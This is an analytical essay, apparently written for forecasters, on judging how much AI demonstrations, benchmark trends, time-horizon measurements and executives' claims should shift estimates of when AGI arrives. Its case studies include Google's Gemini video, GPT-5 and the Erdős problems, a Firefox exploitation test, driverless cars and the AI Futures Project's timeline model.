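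Anyone with the right training can check whether a published proof is correct, but only someone with access to the system can run it again to find out how often it succeeds. A check matters most when the audience has some reason to doubt the announcement. If there is a 5% chance that the company would announce a success after a failed attempt, the ratio in the example falls to 2.3 and the forecast rises only to 37%. If a reliable outside check confirms the result, the forecast rises to the full 43%.

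It is better to list all of a demonstration's flaws and then estimate the two probabilities once than to apply a separate discount for each flaw, because several flaws may explain the same success. For example, if the system had memorised the answer, it hardly matters that the setting was also easy.

### Performance and competence

A demonstration can pass all six questions and still mislead people about what else the system can do. If a stranger translates a difficult French poem well, we can safely assume she could also order dinner in Paris. Related human abilities usually occur together, so one performance is good evidence of general competence. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, argues that people make the same inference about machines, where it is often wrong.

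One of his examples is software that could label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who can do that also knows roughly where the baby is and how its parts fit together. The software of 2015 had only a vague idea of where the baby was, and might also have labelled a collage of body parts as a baby. It was useless for telling a robot how to pick the baby up. Similarly, chess programs played better than any human but could not explain their moves in a way that would teach a beginner.

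Forecasters can avoid reading too much into a demonstration by listing what else a person who gave the same performance could do, and then finding out which of those things the system can do. They can also replace a claim like "the AI understands video" with a literal account of what went in and what came out. The computer scientist Drew McDermott suggested a similar precaution in 1976, when he complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". He advised them to use a label like "G0034" instead, and see whether they could still convince anyone that that part of the program understood something.

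In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) retells McDermott's advice and warns against the related mistake of judging how hard a task is for a machine by how hard it is for people. DeepMind's researchers called the board game Go one of "the most challenging of domains", yet machines mastered it long before they could walk down a crowded pavement. The roboticist Hans Moravec's explanation was that perception and movement have evolved over a billion years, so they feel effortless to us, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels difficult.

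Sceptics can use this to discount feats that impress people because people find them hard. But it should also make them cautious. If much of what people find intellectually demanding is fairly easy for machines, a definition of AGI that covers only mental work may be easier to meet than it sounds. A gap between performance and competence can also close. Robots still can't be trusted to change a nappy, but general-purpose models can now point to the baby in a photograph and describe how it is sitting.

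### The first-step fallacy

A system's real competence at a task may still not be a step towards AGI. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called the assumption that an early success lies on a continuous path to the final goal the "first-step fallacy". On this assumption, any improvement in a program, however trivial, counts as progress towards AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI in the 1960s, took up the term, and his brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the fallacy to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

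The monkey's method has a limit that more climbing can't overcome. For an AI method, nobody knows in advance whether there is a limit short of the goal, or where it is. Mitchell says people called Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 first steps. Deep Blue led to little outside chess, whereas GPT-3's larger successors now write software and prove theorems.

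*Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”* accepts that the fallacy is real but argues that some first steps did lead to more general systems. Its example is DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat a Go champion in 2016. Within four years, its successor MuZero had learned Go, chess, shogi and dozens of video games without knowing the rules in advance. That was a large gain in generality, although these were all games with clear scores.

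Neural networks are a better example because they show both sides of the argument. In 1958 the US Navy demonstrated the perceptron, a simple ancestor of today's networks. According to The New York Times, the Navy expected it to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Brooks traces what happened next in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. Researchers settled on roughly today's artificial neuron by 1960, deep networks overtook other methods of labelling images in 2012, and large language models followed about a decade later. During that time, people declared the approach dead many times.

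The perceptron was therefore a real first step, and machines built on its descendants now talk, see and write. But anyone who took the demonstration as a sign that such machines were near was about half a century too early. Brooks concedes that the researchers who saw no future in backpropagation, the algorithm used to train these neural networks, were wrong, but adds that it would not have been surprising if they had been right.

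A forecaster has to estimate how likely a first success is to lead to further progress. Treating that progress as certain is a fallacy, and ruling it out is just as wrong. The best evidence is what happened after earlier steps. If developers have already improved a method several times by known means, such as more data and computing power, another improvement is likely. If the next step requires an idea that nobody has had yet, the first success is little help in forecasting a date.

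### Google's Gemini video

On 6 December 2023 Google launched its Gemini models with a six-minute video. A man draws, moves objects and makes gestures, while Gemini seems to watch and chat with him aloud. Google later told Bloomberg that it had made the video by giving the model still frames and typed prompts. The video's online description said only that Google had shortened the model's answers and reduced the delays.

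Google's blog post about how it made the video gave some of the prompts. In the video, the man silently makes the hand signs for rock, paper and scissors, and Gemini names the game. In the actual test, Google's staff gave the model pictures of all three signs together, asked what they were doing and added the hint that it was a game.

The third and fourth questions cover most of this. People had picked the right moments and supplied a hint, and a few still images are much easier to handle than live video. The model had answered written questions about pictures. That was worth something in 2023, but the blog post was much better evidence of it than the video.

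By the end of 2024, both OpenAI and Google offered systems that could do what Google had simulated, which was to talk with users about what a camera was showing. The editing was a good reason to doubt that Gemini could do this in December 2023, but it gave little reason to think that the ability was many years away.

### The Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists the hundreds of problems posed by Paul Erdős and marks which are open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved them, and "open" on Bloom's site meant only that he didn't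 know of a solution.

The claim had grown as people repeated it. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces it from a modest first post to one by the mathematician Mark Sellke, and then to Weil's version. Sellke had written accurately that the problems were "listed as open". Weil deleted his post, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised. A forecaster who had moved towards earlier dates because of the claim should have moved nearly all the way back. There was still evidence that GPT-5 was very good at searching the mathematical literature, which Bloom himself called impressive.

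OpenAI had a real result seven months later, when it announced on 20 May 2026 that one of its models had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 (OpenAI, 2026). The conjecture is about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought this number could grow only slightly faster than *n*, so that for any fixed ε > 0 it would stay below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* was large enough. The model showed that for some fixed ε > 0 there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1+ε) such pairs.

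This time the answer was not in the literature, and outsiders could check it. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that Lijie Chen ran the model and that Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof. The paper has no human authors. OpenAI also showed the result to other mathematicians before announcing it. One of them, the Fields medalist Tim Gowers, called it a milestone, and Daniel Litt found it exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026). A separate project later translated the 18-page proof into Lean, a proof checker. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the project had to derive a deep theorem that the original could cite.

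Outsiders could not repeat the result, though. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* notes that the public had no access to the model. The companies with the most impressive mathematical results had also published little about how many problems they had tried, or at what cost.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test of five AI models on open mathematics problems. Before any of the tests, Bloom chose 68 of the 652 open problems on his site for their interest and difficulty. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its answer in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

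Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and varied set-ups. The table covers the five problems that the model solved at least once.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

A company could truthfully have announced that its model had solved problem 548, open for decades, for $363. But all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. The model also made 172 attempts at the other problems without solving any of them. Its attempts clearly did not have equal, independent chances of success, since it solved problem 74 every time and never solved most problems. A showcase of problem 74 would therefore have been a very poor guide to how the model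 did on the rest.

The 3% probably understates the model's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. It also went out of date quickly. By the autumn, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That count includes any solutions people found without AI, but AI probably contributed to many of them, because so many old problems are rarely solved within a few months.

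### Anthropic's browser-security test

Both of the success rates quoted earlier for Claude Mythos's attacks on Firefox, 72% in the full test and 4.4% without two already-fixed bugs, are right. The system card that Anthropic published in April 2026, a long document on the abilities and risks of the model, which it called Mythos Preview, gives the conditions behind them:

- The target was a test program that imitated part of Firefox 147, without the browser's process sandbox and other defences.
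- The model received 50 categories of crash that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found.
- It made five attempts from each category, 250 in all.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report 181 full successes (72.4%) and 29 partial ones (11.6%). Charts show the results without the two bugs, and *Firefox 147*, a web page about the test, transcribes their values.

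| Version of the test | Mythos Preview, full success | Mythos Preview, full or partial | Opus 4.6, full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 72.4% | 84.0% | 0.8% |
| Without the two bugs | 4.4% | 85.2% | About 0% |

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had fixed all the vulnerabilities in the test by the next version, so it is misleading to single out the two bugs as already fixed. They mattered because they were the easiest to exploit, and Mythos Preview nearly always ended up using them, whichever crash it started from. The 250 attempts were therefore much less varied than they sound, and counting different bugs is more informative. Mythos Preview exploited four, and Opus 4.6 exploited one.

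Which percentage matters depends on the question. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, so 72% is relevant to someone worried about software with an easy flaw, though the test left out important defences. AGI requires ability across many different problems, so 4.4% and the count of four bugs are more relevant to AGI timelines. They still show progress over the earlier model, but much less than a jump from 1% to 72% suggests.

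Anthropic repeated the test in June 2026 for the Claude Mythos 5 system card. It reported full success in 70.8% of attempts for Mythos Preview, close to the first result, and 88.4% for Mythos 5. It gave no new figures with the two easy bugs excluded, so the improvement may mostly reflect greater reliability on those bugs.

The best outside evidence comes from a different task. Mozilla's developers used Mythos Preview to look for unknown bugs in the current version of Firefox, so a simplified setting or a memorised answer couldn't explain its success. They found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, according to The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose*. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with a previous record of 76 in March. In Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the developers recall that a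 few months earlier, AI-written bug reports had been known mainly as a waste of time. Mozilla works with Anthropic, so it isn't wholly independent, but its own developers would have had to deal with any false reports. These results show that the model was useful to experts on real software, but they don't confirm the 72%, because finding a bug is a different skill from exploiting it.

### Self-driving cars

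The early demonstrations of self-driving cars were real, but wide service came decades later. A 1987 talk described a driverless car near Munich, but many people didn't see the idea as practical until 2007, when the Pentagon's research agency held a race for driverless vehicles on mock city streets. In 2012, a forerunner of Waymo's cars took Brooks onto a freeway near Google's offices and safely back.

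Many people took such rides as a sign that the technology was nearly ready. Mitchell collects some of the forecasts that followed, all of which were wrong. The Guardian predicted in 2015 that people would become permanent back-seat drivers from 2020, and Business Insider expected 10 million self-driving cars on the road by then. In 2019 Musk promised more than a million within a year.

A smooth ride is weak evidence because a passenger can't judge from it how rarely the car fails. Under the rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure give about 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. A faultless 30-mile ride therefore shows only that the car probably fails less than once in ten miles. Showing that it fails less than once in 100,000 miles takes about 300,000 miles without a failure.

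Rare events have continued to cause problems for driverless cars. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise was the first to run a regular driverless service in central San Francisco. In 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian who had just been hit by another car. GM suspended the service that year and closed Cruise in December 2024. During the December 2025 power cut, Waymo's cars blocked junctions, although they successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day.

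In August 2026, Waymo was the clear leader in driverless taxis in the United States, with a service in about ten cities, and Amazon's Zoox was a distant second. Brooks judged at the start of the year that Tesla did not yet have a comparable service. Nearly 40 years after the Munich talk and 14 years after Brooks's ride, driverless taxis are an ordinary sight in a few cities, but most Americans still can't call one. On a Waymo trip that August, Brooks spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support before the car left him somewhere other than his house.

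In *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) observed that people tend to underestimate how long new technologies take to spread after a proof of concept. He now thinks that even software typically takes 20 years or more. When a reader suggested that AI might be shortening these cycles, he answered that people always think their own time is different. But AI companies' revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025, and live conversation about video went from a staged clip to a product in about a year. Sceptics chose self-driving cars as an example partly because the delay was so long, so forecasters shouldn't assume the same delay for everything.

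The delay between a convincing demonstration and a system people can rely on will probably be long where a rare mistake can kill someone, and shorter where users can easily spot errors and try again. Forecasters should add time between the first convincing demonstration and the date of AGI if their definition requires a system that people can buy and rely on. If it requires only the ability, they should add less, but still enough for the system to become reliable.

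### What makes a demonstration stronger or weaker evidence

| Feature | Stronger | Weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of task | An outsider chose it in advance | The company chose it after seeing results |
| Attempts | The company publishes all of them | The public sees one success |
| Human help | None, or a full account of it | Hidden hints, selection or repairs |
| Setting | Normal working conditions | Obstacles removed or a head start supplied |
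| Training data | Nobody knew the answer beforehand | The answer was already public |
| Outside checks | Outsiders repeat the result | Only the company can examine it |
| Variety | Success on many different problems | Many successes that rely on one weakness |
| Reliability | A low failure rate over long use | One smooth performance |
| Next step | The same method keeps improving | Progress needs an idea nobody has had |

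## How to use repeated measurements instead of single showcases

A showcase presents one success. Repeated measurement means running the same test on each new model and publishing the scores, including the poor ones, so forecasters can compare the latest score with earlier ones.

To use a series of measurements, the forecaster fits a trend to the earlier scores, uses it to calculate today's expected score, and changes the AGI forecast only in response to the difference between the actual and expected scores. Even a record score should change the forecast little if it is on the trend.

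How far a new measurement should move a forecast depends on what the forecaster expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI-safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) looked back at arguments that models might complete eight-hour software tasks half the time by August 2025. Models had not reached that level, but the length of task they could complete was doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. These results should have moved an AGI forecast earlier if it extrapolated the long-run trend, and later if it assumed models would reach eight hours by then.

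### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 points on this scale, and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150. Epoch AI fits a straight line through the models that set a record when they came out. The line has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models.

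On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which raised the record from 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to 174. Five points is normally about four months of progress. Astra was missing from the data Epoch AI used on 1 September, but by 23 October it shared the top spot (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If Astra was released between those dates, the trend would have added 0.7 to 2.7 points by 9 November, so the jump was 2.3 to 4.3 points larger than expected.

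Astra may have been above the trend already, so it is better to compare Fable 5.2 with the line itself.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Trend for 9 November 2026 | 167.9 |
| 90% prediction interval | 164.4 to 173.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |
| Excess over trend | 6.1 points |
| Excess at 14 points a year | About 5 months |

If the trend had continued, a score this high would have had about a 5% chance. But Epoch AI's scores for existing models change over time. When Astra first topped the index, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* listed it at 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By late October Fable 5.1 had 166, and Astra later had 169. The trend line uses the scores of 1 September. If revisions have since raised the top scores by two points, the new score is really about four points above the trend, or three and a half months ahead, which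 is well inside the interval. A careful forecaster would refit the line to current scores before interpreting the gap.

To turn the excess into a change in an AGI forecast, the forecaster also needs to know what each possibility predicted. In this example with invented numbers, the forecaster expected a best score of 168.5 if AGI is near and 167.5 if it is far, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 3 points. For a score *x*, the likelihood ratio is:

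exp([(*x* − 167.5)² − (*x* − 168.5)²] / (2 × 3²))

A score of 168 gives a ratio of 1, which leaves a 20% forecast unchanged. A score of 174 gives a ratio of 1.95 and raises the forecast to 33%, while the corrected score of 172 raises it to 28%. If the forecaster had expected the same score in both cases, even a score of 174 would give a ratio of 1.

A change in the pace of progress would matter much more than a single jump. Suppose someone's median date for AGI is ten years away because they think it needs another 140 points. A jump of six points brings that date forward by five months. If the pace also doubled to 28 points a year, the remaining 134 points would take less than five years.

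Such changes do happen. Before reasoning models, the record rose by about 6 points a year. Someone who extended that trend in September 2024 would have predicted about 146 for November 2026, almost 28 points too low.

The most direct evidence of another change is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

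The public scores are consistent with a speedup, though. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 25 points a year between Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Fable 5.2. Part of the later rise was Anthropic catching up with competitors, since the record across all companies rose by about 21 points over roughly the same year. A calculation that ends on an unusually high score will also exaggerate the pace. One or two more records would show whether Fable 5.2 was a lucky jump or part of a faster trend.

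### Validity, contamination and test setups

Sceptics have a point that few developers validate their benchmarks. When Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it verified one, found three flawed and had too little information to judge the other four.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI also gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of its index. A single number also hides how uneven a model's abilities are. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. If AGI has to match people at nearly all mental work, a forecaster should pay more attention to the weakest areas than to the average.

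Another objection is contamination, where the benchmark's questions or answers are in a model's training data. Researchers can test for this by writing new questions of the same kind. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote more than a thousand new problems modelled on a popular benchmark. Some models were up to 8 percentage points less accurate on these than on the original benchmark, but the leading models' accuracy dropped very little.

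Contamination has been more serious on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs in open-source software. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, after finding that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or other details for some tasks. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that its models often failed, and found that at least 59% had tests that rejected correct solutions. The benchmark therefore overstated models' ability on some tasks and understated it on others.

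A constant amount of contamination would raise every score without changing the slope of the trend. Growing contamination makes the trend too steep, and contamination is likely to grow as a benchmark ages and more people discuss its answers online. New or secret tasks are the best protection.

Scores also depend on the setup, which is the software that presents a task to the model and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 puts models into unfamiliar games without instructions. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1%. In November, ARC Prize verified a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%, below the 79% that *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports for Claude Fable 5.2.

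The choice of setup changed the score by 30 points and determined which company appeared to lead. A comparison between March and November should use the standard setup, where scores still rose from under 1% to at least 70% in eight months. Scores on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, had also risen sharply within about a year and a half, so forecasters had reason to expect a rapid rise.

### How METR measures time horizons

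Most benchmarks have a maximum score, which makes long trends hard to follow. METR avoids this by measuring tasks in human time. It pays skilled people to do each task and takes an average of the successful attempts. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. One way to write the curve is:

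P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *b* is how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. In early 2026 the best public model had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but its 80% horizon was a little over one hour. A *b* of 0.6 would produce that gap.

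People often misread the measure. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) points out that a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for 12 hours, because a model may finish a task much faster than a person. The horizon also doesn't measure how well the model does jobs unlike the test tasks, which mostly involve software.

In March 2025, METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. After METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the recent pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already using much of their computing power for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success.

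Statisticians have questioned whether each doubling of a model's time horizon represents the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that it does. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the early growth in time horizons thus required little extra ability. This criticism applies less to recent growth, since leading models passed 30 minutes some time ago.

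The human times are uncertain too. METR leaves out people's failed attempts, and sometimes it has to estimate a time because nobody succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting the failures raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a consistent error in the human times could make horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Yet the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Forecasters should therefore trust the trend more than any statement that a model has reached a particular number of hours. The doubling time itself could still be wrong if METR's stronger workers did the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

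Time horizons also add little evidence beyond the capabilities index. Donahue found that combined scores on other benchmarks accounted for 98% of the variation in time horizons across 14 recent models. A forecaster who has updated on an unexpectedly high index score should barely update again when METR publishes an unexpectedly long horizon for the same model.

METR has also been running out of tasks. Most of the original ones took people eight hours or less, and METR (2026) acknowledged that by February 2026 leading models had nearly exhausted even the expanded set. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged the model to be roughly on trend, partly from information that Anthropic supplied. In November, METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks whose results a program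 can check, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. It based its finding of a step up mainly on one task, which involved training a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit METR's summary.

On 20 November METR released a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that the models did worse where success depended on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at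 scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

METR can't afford to time many people on work that takes weeks, so it has to estimate how long such tasks take. The newest time horizons therefore rest more on guesswork than the old ones did. Forecasters can no longer treat the time horizon as precise, and should put more weight on whether models improve at the judgement tasks.

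### Measures closer to real work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as design, architecture and video. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

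A percentage can't keep rising in a straight line, so it is better to fit the trend to the odds of success. The odds grew 27-fold in just over a year, doubling about every two and a half months. At that pace, the success rate would reach 90% around August 2027. Two scores are too few for a reliable prediction, but forecasters can check it. If the rate is still near 50% that month, the remaining projects are harder than the ones AI has already completed.

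The index covers projects with a clear brief and a finished product. It leaves out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, so even a score of 100% would not mean that AI could replace most remote workers.

A better test of usefulness is whether AI makes people faster at their own jobs. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) tested this with 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 tasks they needed to do on large software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

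METR began a larger version of the trial in August 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both results were compatible with no effect. METR thought these figures understated the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most. The experiment therefore tended to leave out the cases most favorable to AI, which are the ones a showcase selects, and METR decided to redesign it.

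The first trial is therefore poor evidence about what AI can do in late 2026. But it still shows that people who use AI every day can be wrong even about whether it speeds them up, which is a reason to discount testimonials.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thought the AI Digest survey largely supported him, since respondents predicted benchmark scores well but overestimated public concern. However, Epoch named AI companies' revenue as a possible counterexample.

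Evidence from 2026 fits Patel's remark less well. The Remote Labor Index measures work that clients pay for, and scores on it rose about as steeply as those on many academic benchmarks. Hong's results and METR's judgement tasks still support Patel, because record-setting models couldn't do an employee's work to the required standard or design a useful test. Models have quickly become more useful on separate, well-specified projects, but their judgement and reliability across a whole job now seem to be improving more slowly. Sceptics who expect that gap to last should say what score on such tests would change their minds.

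### From measurements to dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has built one of the most detailed models for using these trends to forecast when AI will reach certain milestones. The first milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

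The group originally extrapolated METR's time horizons. But nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, and small disagreements about whether growth will speed up produce very different dates. In the summer of 2026, the group added two other measures, coding uplift (how many times faster engineers work with AI) and AI companies' revenue. Each forecaster weights the three methods and combines the results.

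The group prefers uplift, and a simple version of that method needs only three numbers. It assumes that uplift minus one, the extra speed due to AI, grows exponentially:

months = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The extra speed (uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the automated coder in spring 2028. Changing one number at a time shows which assumptions affect the date most.

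| Assumption changed | Months to an automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Uplift needed is 32 | 25 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 |
| Doubling time is 3.6 months | 15 |
| Doubling time is 10 months | 42 |

The result depends much more on today's uplift and its doubling time than on the target. Forecasters don't know the uplift or the doubling time well. The figure of 4 is the average answer in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, while 1.04 comes from the new recruits in METR's follow-up trial.

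The doubling time also relies on staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The group accepts that employees probably exaggerate, but argues that this matters only if the exaggeration has grown. However, constant exaggeration can matter too. In METR's 2025 trial, developers estimated their uplift at 1.25 when it was actually 0.84, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor in both surveys, their true uplift rose from 0.84 to 2.7. The later figure is still above Kokotajlo's estimate of 2, but the earlier one is below 1, so there was no extra speed to double and the surveys can't provide a doubling time. Kokotajlo uses a doubling time of five months, longer than the surveys suggest, partly because he defers to colleagues.

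He finds it striking that all three methods give similar dates. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the methods were independent, but the same people chose the inputs for each, including the time horizon and the revenue that would correspond to an automated coder. They admit that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that fitted their views. Another member of the group lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, to allow for errors in the model.

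An automated coder would not be AGI. The model gets from one to the other by assuming that automated research speeds up further research, and the strength of that feedback largely determines the time between them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if the acceleration METR found at Anthropic compounds, naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A doubling of speed is hard to reconcile with the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments already limits research, but such a shortage could still slow research later.

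The AI Futures Project's forecasts are also conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone using its dates in an ordinary AGI forecast has to account for the chance that regulation, a war or a company's own decision to pause will slow development.

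## How to weigh company statements and investment

Forecasters can partly check evidence from repeated tests. Company statements and investment are harder to use, because forecasters have to guess how likely the same statements and spending would be if AGI were far away.

### Jensen Huang's two declarations

On 6 September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, celebrated the launch of GPT-6 Astra by writing on X that AGI had arrived. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was his second such declaration of the year. In March he had cited the success of OpenClaw, an AI agent, and claimed that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, but not Nvidia.

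Huang would almost certainly have made the September declaration even if AGI were decades away, since he had already made it about weaker systems. On an earnings call on 26 August, he had called the AGI milestone senseless and said that AGI already existed for certain tasks. He changed his opinion of the milestone within eleven days but kept the same sales pitch. On the call he stressed the need for more computing power, and in the September post he noted that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. He also said that 400,000 needed to come online, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*.

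Suppose Huang had a 0.9 probability of making such a declaration in 2026 if AGI was near and 0.8 if it was far. The likelihood ratio is 1.13, which raises a 20% forecast to 22%. The declaration was also inaccurate. Astra completed only about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard, so it couldn't do nearly all mental work as well as skilled people. The number of chips was the most useful part of Huang's post, because computing power affects how fast AI improves.

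### Lab leaders' dates

The people who run AI laboratories mostly give early dates. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. In November his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg. The median expert on the LEAP panel said 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century.

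Different definitions explain only part of the gap. Legg's "Minimal AGI" is a lower bar than the panel's strict definition, but Hassabis uses AGI to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. This standard is at least as demanding as the panel's, yet his date is about twenty years earlier.

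Legg's forecast is unusually old. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that he expected human-level AI around 2028, so he didn't choose the date to please the investors of 2026. But because the date has barely changed in 15 years, it can't depend much on what he has recently seen inside Google.

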